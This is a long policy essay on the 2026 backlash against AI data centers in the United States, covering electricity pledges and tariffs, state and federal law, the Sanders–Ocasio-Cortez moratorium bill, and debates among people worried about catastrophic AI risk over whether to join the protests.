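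In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed an agreement with the White House on electricity costs, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to build, bring or buy the new power their data centers need, pay for grid upgrades, negotiate separate rates with utilities, and pay for the power built for them even if they don't use it. The agreement's text, published as the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), contains no penalties or reporting requirements. In July, the White House added nearly 200 more participants, according to Merino's *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* (2026).

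The law firm McDermott points out in *7 tech giants pledge to self-supply power for data centers* that the pledge does not specify the type of power or whether it must be generated on site. xAI could therefore sign it while running gas turbines in Southaven without air permits.

### Tariffs for large users

Electricity tariffs, the rates and conditions that a utility applies to its customers with a regulator's approval, are a stronger protection because they are legally binding. A tariff for large users typically requires a data center to pay for a minimum amount of power, so that other customers don't have to pay for new power lines if the data center closes or never reaches full size. A New Jersey bill would require data centers of 100 MW or more to commit for at least ten years to at least 85 percent of the service they request, according to Data Center Frontier's *AI Infrastructure’s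 Next Bottleneck May Be Public Acceptance*.

Developers can also negotiate weaker versions of these rules. In September 2026 the Texas utility commission dropped a nonrefundable connection fee it had proposed in March and gave developers more time to meet construction milestones (DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that the way utilities make money complicates such efforts. Regulated utilities generally earn a return on what they build, so they have a reason to welcome large customers.

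PJM, which runs the grid in much of the Mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, has proposed a tougher condition. From June 2027, new users of 50 MW or more that have not secured their own generating capacity would lose power first when supply is short. PJM would compensate them for those cuts, but it noted that signatories of the White House pledge must waive the money (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). So even an unenforceable promise can give a regulator something to hold companies to. The plan was awaiting federal approval in August and depends on states to decide who pays.

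Regulators also need to know which projects will actually be built. In October, the Energy Department asked for a system to track whether each project in PJM opens, shrinks or fails, so that the right customers pay for new power plants, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026).

The House also addressed costs in September, when it voted 417–3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act (Hale (2026), in *Bill to make AI data centers pay for power grid upgrades*). The bill would only require state regulators to consider making large users pay the full cost they add, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce*.

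The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on December 3, goes further. It directs federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. By one estimate, they would contribute about $55 billion to transmission over ten years, $35 billion more than under earlier policy (Edwards 2026, in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The extra $3.5 billion a year would matter to households, but it would hardly deter the largest American technology companies because it is only about half a percent of the $670 billion they were expected to spend on computing in 2026.

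### Payments to the places that say yes

A payment written into a contract is easier to enforce than a national pledge. Saline Township's $14 million came from a court settlement, so the township can go back to court if the developer doesn't pay. Microsoft says it is funding more than $25 million of water and sewer improvements near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia. *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the economist Jacob Hochard expects companies to offer more projects like this, such as roads, schools and ballparks, because residents can see them and know who paid. It also reports that Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about pending projects.

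Loudoun County, Virginia, shows the limits of such benefits. Data centers provide almost half of its property tax revenue, and the county has cut its residential tax rate by nearly 40 percent in eight years, according to MultiState, a government relations firm. Few places have gained as much, yet in March 2025 the county's board ended by-right development of data centers, so every new one now needs a public hearing.

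### Building where there is less resistance

Some developers go to counties where officials want them. In the spring of 2026, the commissioners of Box Elder County, Utah, unanimously advanced a 40,000-acre data center project despite protests, according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*. But opponents can still vote out the officials who approve a project. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that in 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, ousted the entire town council after it approved an Amazon data center.

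New York's ban on fracking, a method of extracting gas from rock, shows how little one state's refusal can affect a national industry. The state stopped issuing permits in 2008 and announced a ban in 2014. Over the next nine years, American gas production grew by more than 40 percent, and output in neighboring Pennsylvania grew even faster. New York still burned gas from other states. A data center is easier to move than a gas field, so projects refused by one state should move to another even more easily. However, the comparison would fail if several of the states with the most available power refused at the same time.

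A company can avoid searching for a new community by enlarging an existing campus, as Amazon has done at New Carlisle. This works only while the site has spare land and power, and neighbors who tolerated the first generators may object to more.

Developers can also split a project to stay below a legal threshold. Project Jupiter's developers did this in New Mexico by seeking separate air permits for its two gas plants. Regulators can prevent this by counting connected projects together, if the law allows it.

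On-site power reduces a data center's need for a grid connection but puts a power plant closer to the neighbors. Liu and colleagues cite a BloombergNEF estimate that all the gas plants planned for American data center sites would raise the country's power-sector emissions by about 10 percent from 2025 levels. In the summer of 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance exempting power plants not connected to the grid from some acid rain rules, which makes on-site gas plants easier to permit.

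### The Gulf and orbit

Companies can also build abroad, as they did in Johor during Singapore's pause. In Phillips-Robins's model, a large data center takes about 22 months to start running in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), compared with 24 in the United States. They rank first and second of the ten countries in the model. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

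Those rankings leave out the war with Iran. On March 7, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. A month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened technology infrastructure in a video that showed OpenAI's Stargate site in the UAE. Phillips-Robins cites an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage.

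In the model, a short war that delayed construction by six months would leave returns in the UAE about 1.7 percent below those in the United States. A long war would leave them 7.8 percent below and drop the UAE to sixth place. A company that leaves Ohio for Abu Dhabi to escape a zoning dispute may therefore be taking on a larger risk.

Data centers in orbit would have no neighbors to oppose them. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites carrying its AI chips by early 2027, and SpaceX asked regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites as data centers. But Google's analysis depended on launch prices falling below $200 per kilogram, which the company thought might happen by the mid-2030s. The hardware would also be hard to repair. Orbital data centers are unlikely to replace many of the sites that companies need in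 2027 or 2028.

### States that overrule their towns

A state can remove a local government's power to refuse projects. Michigan's Democrats did this for solar farms when rural counties were blocking them, according to *Capital control* (Aton and Tomich, 2026). West Virginia's Republicans did it for data centers in 2025. Their law bars counties and towns from limiting data centers and sends most of the tax revenue to the state, MultiState reports. The state senate president has said that some members want to restore local control, but the governor opposes reopening the matter.

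Other states have since gone the opposite way:

- South Dakota barred the state from overriding local limits on data centers in March 2026, according to Haiar (2026), in *Data center restrictions signed into South Dakota law*.
- Florida preserved local zoning power and restricted nondisclosure agreements in a law that took effect in July, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Florida Data Center Law Takes Effect July 1*.
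- Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered in August that data centers must get local approval before the state issues permits, the law firm McGuireWoods (2026) reports.

Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026) argues that state preemption worked for housing but is unlikely to work for data centers, because state politicians now face the same angry voters as local councils. The experience of these three states supports that view. Texas may provide another test, since San Marcos banned data centers through its zoning code in June and a state senator promised a legal challenge (Hallas 2026, *First Texas city to ban data centers faces promise of legal challenge*).

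Even if a state removes local zoning power, other local bodies may still be able to block data centers. In April 2026, the utilities authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, stopped providing new water and sewer connections to data centers for 12 months, according to Data Center Frontier. A state law that covered only zoning would leave such a decision in place.

### What federal law covers

The main federal measures do not override local decisions on where data centers go. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centers, including those on federal land. But the vast majority are on private land, where state and local governments decide where they can go.

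The December 2026 permitting law also does not stop a council from refusing to rezone a farm. It shortens the time for filing lawsuits, narrows who can sue and restricts courts' power to halt construction, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs law to speed up energy projects*. It also weakens states' power to challenge projects over water quality and to delay some interstate power lines. These changes could hurt opponents who rely on federal environmental reviews, as those fighting Project Jupiter's pipeline did. But Mariel Nanasi, whose group is fighting that project, told Bloomberg that opponents "still have the power to block many destructive projects".

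Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws also mostly leaves data centers alone. It called for a federal law that would override state AI rules but not state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The Regulatory Review, citing the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, notes that this exemption is missing from another part of the order, which tells agencies to find federal money they could withhold from states with "onerous" AI laws. A county's zoning code would be hard to describe as an AI law, but a state moratorium aimed at AI data centers might put federal money at greater risk.

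Congress could still go further. Reason cites the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which limited local zoning power over cell towers, as a precedent. Towns can still decide where a tower goes, but they cannot ban wireless service or refuse a tower because of radio emissions that meet federal limits. The law and lobbying firm Bracewell (2026) discusses gas pipelines and long-distance power lines as other precedents. A similar law for data centers would limit councils' power more than anything Congress has done so far.

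It would also divide Trump's party. In August, Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, drafted a bill to do the reverse. The *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (Barrett, 2026) would bar federal agencies from overriding local siting decisions on land the federal government doesn't own, or from requiring local governments to give up that authority to receive federal funds for data centers.

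### Campaign money and the November results

The AI industry has spent heavily on elections, but not mainly to defend data centers. By April 2026, Leading the Future, a political group that supports rapid AI development, had raised $125 million, according to Tran. A rival network whose only disclosed donor was Anthropic had spent millions on candidates who favored safety rules. Tran found that both sides' advertising focused on innovation, regulation and competition with other countries, while residents worried about bills, water and secrecy.

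Before November, three governors who had welcomed data centers moved toward new conditions or fewer incentives as electricity bills rose. Shapiro had been enthusiastic about data centers, and the governors of Illinois and Maryland had offered tax breaks to attract them. In November, voters in at least nine states elected Democratic governors who had campaigned on pauses or restrictions, according to Liu and colleagues. It is uncertain how many will follow through, and Governor-elect Hinojosa of Texas has already tried to reassure businesses.

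In Washington, lawmakers moved to make data centers pay while helping them get power. The Senate passed the permitting bill 62–33 on November 19, just over two weeks after the election. Fifteen Democrats supported it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. Two Democratic and two Republican senators had introduced the bill in September, so the timing doesn't show that the election caused the vote. But the legislation gave both parties a way to act on electricity bills without supporting a pause.

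### Whether better terms last

The new electricity terms could outlast the protests, because a ten-year minimum payment still binds a company after local opposition fades. Amazon, by contrast, could start using nondisclosure agreements again next year. Opponents deserve only part of the credit for the new terms, because regulators also had to stop speculative projects from distorting their plans. When the House passed its bill, analysts at ClearView Energy Partners said it would "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making (Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

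Higher costs alone probably won't slow construction much. In Phillips-Robins's model, doubling the price of electricity lowers a data center's value by only about 4 percent. Minimum payments might even speed up serious projects by driving speculative ones out of the queue for grid connections. But these payments leave many complaints unresolved, since only about a fifth of the opponents Gallup surveyed mentioned higher bills or other costs.

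Terms that delay projects could have a larger effect. A company that must supply its own power may have to wait for turbines or fuel cells, and Pennsylvania's order keeps developers from getting state permits while a town is still deciding. Data Center Frontier, a trade publication, expects the industry's growth to become "more selective, more negotiated" rather than stop. But if negotiations delay a project by a year, the delay costs the developer about 60 percent more than losing a typical state's tax breaks would.

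## What opponents of risky AI should make of the backlash

Some people want to slow AI because they think a powerful enough system could cause a global catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Few of the residents who fight data centers give that as their reason. The two groups could still help each other, but people who fear a catastrophe disagree about whether to join the protests.

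### What the federal bill would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont tried to combine the two causes in a bill he introduced on March 25, 2026. The bill would halt construction of AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes a set of laws on AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

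The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It also covers any site above 20 MW that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that uses liquid cooling. Racks of current AI chips draw several times 20 kilowatts, so almost any large new AI data center would qualify, even if its owner refused to say what the computers were for. Connected sites under common control count as one data center, so a developer couldn't stay below 20 MW by dividing a campus the way Project Jupiter's developers divided their gas plants between two air permits.

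Construction and upgrading "may not commence or proceed" during the moratorium. That wording would stop half-built sites, and the bill lacks the exemptions that protected Nebius in Birmingham and Independence. The ban on upgrading would presumably also keep owners from replacing old chips with faster ones, since the definition of a data center includes its equipment. Data centers already running could continue to operate.

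To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that ensure the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten workers' well-being, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains from AI, and policies prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers create union jobs, receive no subsidies, do not raise consumers' bills and do not harm the environment. Affected communities can reject them.

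Congress would have to meet all these conditions and also expressly end the moratorium. *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, a defense of the bill, wrongly says that any one of eight kinds of law would be enough, but the bill joins the conditions with "and". Some of them would be very hard to guarantee, such as that data centers do no harm to the environment. But Congress can always repeal its own laws, so in practice the pause would last until a majority wanted to end it and either the president agreed or Congress overrode a veto.

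The bill also tries to keep data centers from moving to other countries. The Commerce Department would have to block exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. The ban would also cover equipment that a foreign buyer resells to a third country or passes to someone else in the same country. Hardly any country could have laws matching the whole list, so at first the ban would stop nearly all such exports.

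The AI Now Institute, which also wants a federal moratorium, calls local opposition a collective action problem. When one district refuses a data center, developers try neighboring districts with weaker protections, and a data center in one town can raise bills for a utility's customers across the region. A national pause would prevent developers from moving to another county or state, and the export ban would make it much harder for them to build abroad instead, as companies did in Johor during Singapore's pause.

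*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) already proposed a similar trade rule to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Under that plan, an international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. Sanders's version would be quicker to set up because it needs no treaty, but it would also require other countries to match American conditions on jobs and the environment that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

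The export ban would still leave some ways around the pause. China makes its own AI chips, and the bill doesn't stop American companies from renting computers already running abroad.

The bill has little chance for now. The Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in a report carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). In July, Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) found that it had gained relatively little support in Congress, although Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had since called for a national moratorium. Even after the Democratic gains in November, the bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to become law.

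### Why Sanders starts with buildings

Senator Bernie Sanders's argument for the data center moratorium bill begins with catastrophic risk and mass unemployment. The bill's findings cite computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI wipes out humanity and quote the heads of AI companies on the jobs they expect AI to eliminate. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), published by his office, Sanders said that Congress is "way behind" in understanding the technology and that a pause would give democracy time to catch up.

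The findings also note that some industry leaders have said they would accept a slowdown. In 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would, but only if other countries slowed down too. Sanders's office presents the export ban as a way to meet that condition, since it would "stop a global race". The ban would make it harder for countries that depend on American chips to compete, but it wouldn't by itself get them to agree to slow down, and Hassabis also wanted other companies to stop.

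Catastrophic risk is less prominent in Ocasio-Cortez's announcement of the House version. The Senate announcement listed "the future of humanity" among the things that harmful AI products could threaten, where hers lists "long-term economic and social stability". This may be only a choice of words, but it shows how easily a shared program could drop the concerns of people worried about catastrophe.

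### The case for an alliance

Ordinary people have no vote on whether a company trains a more capable model, but a new data center may need a rezoning, a water connection and an air permit, and residents can speak at a hearing or collect signatures for a referendum. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) therefore treats a moratorium as a bargaining tool, "the only leverage we have" to bring AI under democratic control. The leverage is real where a government controls a lot of capacity, but a county with one proposed site has much less. Delay is so expensive that companies facing a long freeze in Texas might accept rules on their models that they would otherwise fight.

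A pause could also allow more time for safety research and legislation, an argument that appeals even to some critics of the Sanders bill. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a March 2026 essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI risk, concedes that a pause of 6 to 12 months might leave the most important decisions to a more competent presidential administration. The essay also asks what Sanders would do with the extra time. The question is fair because the bill funds no safety research and sets no deadline for Congress.

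The backlash brings in people whom warnings about rogue AI would probably never reach. In December 2025, more than 200 groups led by the environmental organization Food and Water Watch asked Congress for a national moratorium, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, from Senator Sanders's office. The AAUP, a professors' association, later joined a national nurses' union in endorsing the Sanders and AOC bill. Jacobin lists conservative farmers in Michigan and teenagers in Georgia among the local opponents. Opponents won nearly every local vote on data centers in 2026, which a campaign about catastrophic risk alone would have had little hope of doing.

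Supporters also hope that protests will make politicians consider measures that once seemed extreme. Sanders wrote in February that people had called his proposal "radical, fringe and Luddite" a few months earlier, and added, "Well, not any more." Events in Maine, New York and Texas have since supported that claim. But all three states acted mainly over electricity, water or local complaints, so pausing data centers has become a normal idea in American politics faster than pausing AI has.

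The LessWrong essay's preferred outcome is for the Sanders bill to make a pause on AI seem possible and then fail. This would be hard to arrange, because a bill that everyone expects to fail may not persuade anyone that a pause is realistic.

### Allies with different reasons

Andy Masley shares the fear of advanced AI but considers the backlash neutral to somewhat negative for efforts to make AI safe. His first reason is that opponents mostly have other concerns. Gallup found that they mainly name resources, pollution and costs, and Masley cites a Heatmap poll in which very few gave reasons related to catastrophic risk, even when they could write as much as they liked.

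A farmer worried about a well and a researcher worried about rogue AI can both vote for a moratorium. But if a company offers better terms, the farmer may drop the fight while the researcher still objects. In Tucson, Beale switched to air cooling, which used far less water but didn't change what the computers would be able to do.

Masley also fears that a moratorium will take the place of rules on AI models. He imagines two candidates, one who wants heavy regulation of the AI industry to prevent catastrophes and one who wants to ban data centers. Voters would probably see the second as tougher on AI. Once a politician has credit for "doing something about AI", a bill on frontier models may look unnecessary. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and his coauthor Nathan Sanders raise a related worry, that a focus on data centers obscures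 the political and financial power of AI companies.

The Sanders bill addresses this objection by making federal review of AI products a condition for ending the pause. Most actual responses to the backlash fit Masley's prediction better. For example, neither the data center provisions of the law Trump signed in December nor Pennsylvania's order on local approval limits what a company may train. Masley allows that the public might get both moratoriums and serious regulation of models, and says he doesn't know which will happen.

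The LessWrong essay adds that a bill from Sanders could turn AI safety into a partisan cause and let opponents dismiss later rules on computing as "left-wing populist environmentalism dressed up in safety language". The risk is real for the federal bill, since all nine House cosponsors are Democrats. It is much smaller for local campaigns, because most of the places that voted for restrictions in November had supported Trump in 2024.

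### False claims and trust

Masley thinks that many popular claims about data centers are wrong, and that people who worry about AI should not repeat them just because they are useful. One of his examples is an influential headline about a data center "guzzling" water until nearby taps ran dry. The article was about the effects of the data center's construction, not the water it used once it was running.

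His objection is partly about persuasion. People who warn about advanced AI are asking the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction. If they also make careless claims about water, which anyone can check, they give listeners a reason to dismiss their other warnings. False claims may also attract supporters who don't want to examine evidence, which is a problem for a movement facing such an uncertain risk.

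An alliance could survive without any of those claims. Satellite measurements support the complaints about nitrogen oxides in Southaven, and Tucson's residents had the city's figures for Project Blue's water use. Masley says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false statistics. But a group that joins a coalition can't control what the other members say, so it would sometimes have to correct its allies in public.

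Masley also worries that anger at data centers encourages people to dismiss AI as useless. Someone who thinks each prompt wastes a bottle of water may refuse to try a chatbot and never see how quickly the models are improving. This surely happens, but the Annenberg survey suggests it isn't true of most opponents, since frequent AI users were almost as likely as nonusers to oppose a local data center.

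### Who loses computing first

A shortage of data centers would probably hurt ordinary users before it hurt the training of frontier models, which is the part that worries Masley. AI companies would just pay more, according to a commenter on *NIMBYism as an AI governance tool*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who work on AI risk. The commenter compares using zoning to keep these companies out of data centers with using it to make Elon Musk homeless.

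Epoch AI's figures allow a rough estimate of how long the companies could keep doing this. They used less than half of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and total capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year. If a national pause and export ban froze the total, the leading developers could at least double their own share by outbidding everyone else. Doubling takes about nine months at the usual growth rate, so they could keep expanding at that pace for about that long, although by then no one else would have any AI computing left. In reality, rising prices would slow them sooner, and a partial restriction would give them much longer.

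*Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution*, a Jacobin article against the moratorium, warns that a pause meant to stop the concentration of wealth is likely to make it worse. For example, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX already have large data centers and could charge more for them if nobody else were allowed to build. Supporters could reply that the bill requires companies to share their wealth, but that would come only at the end of the pause.

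MacCarthy and Klaus expect the same shortage to ease the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, because each would have less to fear from the other's next model. They call the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies would be better off holding back but each keeps going because it can't rely on the other to do the same.

This depends on what the companies think they are racing for. MacCarthy and Klaus believe existing models are good enough for almost all normal business uses, and note that spending on Anthropic's expensive Fable 5 model leveled off at about 11 percent of revenue from its tools. If another model would bring in only a few more customers, higher costs should discourage training. But a model that could automate AI research might give the first company to have it a lead that no rival could close, so a company would have good reason to cut off paying customers to build it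 first. The argument is therefore weakest in the situation that people who fear catastrophe consider most dangerous.

### China and hidden sites

According to the LessWrong essay, a unilateral American pause would not slow China. The essay's preferred solution is a treaty banning the development of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with international monitoring of data centers.

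The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to slow frontier development, thinks an American slowdown would also slow China. Its *How to pace the US frontier* argues that Chinese companies learn from American models by training on their outputs, and could steal the models or the methods behind them. If American models were less capable, Chinese companies would have less to copy. China would still progress, but more slowly, and the American lead might still shrink.

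Masley is more concerned that governments could lose track of the computers. He considers it lucky that frontier models need a few enormous campuses, which governments can easily find. Local opposition could push companies toward smaller buildings, foreign countries or even orbit, where the computers would be harder to inspect. Using smaller buildings is technically possible because companies can already train one model across several sites.

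Local disputes have also made data centers easier to monitor. Reporters investigating Project Blue revealed that Amazon was behind it, and Pima County now requires companies to identify themselves before a vote. In Memphis and Southaven, opponents used aerial photographs and public records to count xAI's turbines. The Sanders bill would go much further, with quarterly public reports on every AI data center's energy use and land agreements, backed by inspections and subpoenas. Whether opposition makes AI easier or harder to govern probably depends on how many companies avoid it by moving to places where they are harder to regulate.

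### What happens when a pause ends

A pause on construction doesn't stop people from improving algorithms. One reply to the LessWrong essay warns that a pause could therefore create an "overhang", a gap between what developers know how to build and what they have enough computing power to run. When construction resumed, developers might quickly produce dangerous systems that nobody knew how to handle.

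Suppose a one-year freeze held computing constant when it would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold. If all the missing capacity then opened at once, developers would get a year's growth in a single step and combine it with a year of better algorithms. Safety researchers would have had no intermediate models to study.

A real jump would almost certainly be smaller. Large data centers take about two years to start running, so most of the missing capacity would arrive gradually. Chip manufacturers would also have made fewer chips while their customers had nowhere to install them. Half-built sites are the main exception, because builders could finish them soon after the pause ended. The law that ended the moratorium could require a gradual restart, but the Sanders bill doesn't require one.

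Local pauses pose little risk of this kind. They expire on different dates and affect a small part of national capacity, so they can't hold back enough computing to cause a jump. The overhang is a problem only for a pause large enough to slow AI substantially.

### Restrictions for 2028 and a forecast for 2027

The dispute looks different if the most dangerous systems are about to arrive. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI, even if those humans were the best in the world. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

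Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by the research group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it did historically, and that AI may account for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. They then used several methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, matched to the present speedup | February 2027 |
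| Extending the recent rate of progress in research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growing effect of better models on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs | Late 2027 |
| Extending workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times. Three months earlier, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50 percent chance of such a system before 2029. The forecasts have changed a lot since then and could change again, but it would be imprudent to plan on the assumption that they are wrong.

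New local restrictions would mainly affect data center capacity due in 2028, because most of the capacity due in 2027 is already under construction. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will run on data centers that councils approved long before or never had the power to refuse.

Limits in 2028 might still matter, because computing power also determines how many copies of such a system can work at once and how many experiments they can run. The AI Futures Project thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the risks are greater and AI can help with safety research. In one of its examples, AI takes 1.5 years to go from fully automating programming to surpassing top experts. A freeze in Texas from January to September 2027 would set national capacity back by at most 68 days, about an eighth of those 1.5 years, and would delay AI progress by even less.

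The Sanders bill would work faster because it covers sites already under construction. If it took effect on January 1, 2027, and capacity would otherwise have kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the country would have about 38 percent less computing by July than it would without the bill, and 62 percent less by the end of the year. Masley accepts that a national moratorium with strict export controls could be good policy, and says this is the main way he could be wrong about the backlash. He and the bill's supporters therefore disagree mainly about whether local protests are likely to lead to one. Nothing in Congress suggests they will by January.

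If dangerous systems are further away, perhaps in the 2030s, local restrictions would have years to accumulate and voters would have several elections in which to extend them, though companies would also have longer to find other sites. If dangerous systems arrive by 2027, local protests would have very little direct effect. People worried about AI would then have a different reason to approach the protesters, who already have a mass movement when there isn't time to build another. They would have to persuade the protesters within months to demand limits on training as well as on data centers.

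### Rules on training

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe before using it to develop its successors. Companies could use such systems internally, so the Sanders bill's review of products "before those products are released" might never cover them. Congress could therefore meet every condition in the bill without addressing this danger.

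The AI Futures Project's proposals from August address it directly. They followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The group suggests four kinds of rule:

- A temporary pause under which companies must use all their computing to serve outside customers.
- Minimum shares, for example 70 percent of computing for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results the company publishes. This would leave 5 percent for making models more capable.
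- A requirement that companies use only AI that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The first two would spare customers and restrict training, the reverse of what Masley expects from data center moratoriums. They also would not require blocking construction. But they depend on auditors with extensive access to the companies, and the last option needs assessors who can put a number on the risk of human extinction. A construction ban is much cruder but much easier to check, since an inspector only has to see whether anyone is building.

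### Safety conditions on a local permit

A council that can refuse a data center might instead approve it with AI safety conditions. A county could use its zoning rules to bar companies from running models in local data centers if nobody has tested those models for dangerous abilities. Campaigners could propose the same rule in a ballot measure, which would make voters think about what an untested model is even if the measure failed.

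Such a clause would probably not survive in court. Local governments have only the powers their states give them, and zoning generally deals with a building's effects on the land and people around it. A model's ability to help someone make a weapon in another country is a poor fit for zoning. When a government demands land or money in return for a permit, the Supreme Court also requires the demand to be related to the project's effects and roughly proportional to them. A county that charged developers a fee for AI safety research would have trouble meeting that test.

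The clause could also put the rest of the county's rules at risk. Trump's order against state AI laws poses little threat to an ordinary zoning code, but a code that regulates models would be much easier to attack.

There are practical problems as well. The company applying for the permit is often a data center developer with no control over the models, and it may not have a customer yet. Beale had none in December 2025. A customer may also train a single model at sites in different states. Few county planning departments could judge whether the model's safety tests were any good.

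Disclosure conditions are more promising. A council could require the owner to name the operator, report the site's power use and announce any change of tenant, all of which are also relevant to noise, water and the grid. Power records might help outsiders recognize large training runs, which draw steadier power than inference does. The records would make it harder for companies to hide where they train models, though they would not show what those models could do.

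Brookings recommends community benefit agreements for protecting residents. Because these agreements are contracts, a company could also agree in one to safety tests that a council has no power to impose. But the company that develops the model would have to sign, and it could build elsewhere if the terms were demanding. Most towns would also probably ask for local benefits, such as a fire station, before safety tests.

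States have better tools, because many already give data centers valuable tax breaks and could offer them only to companies that let independent auditors examine their most capable models. A company could refuse and pay the tax, so the condition would be easier to defend than a ban. An audit would cost far less than a large site's tax breaks are worth, and for many companies it would also be cheaper than moving. The federal government might still threaten to withhold money from a state that set this condition.
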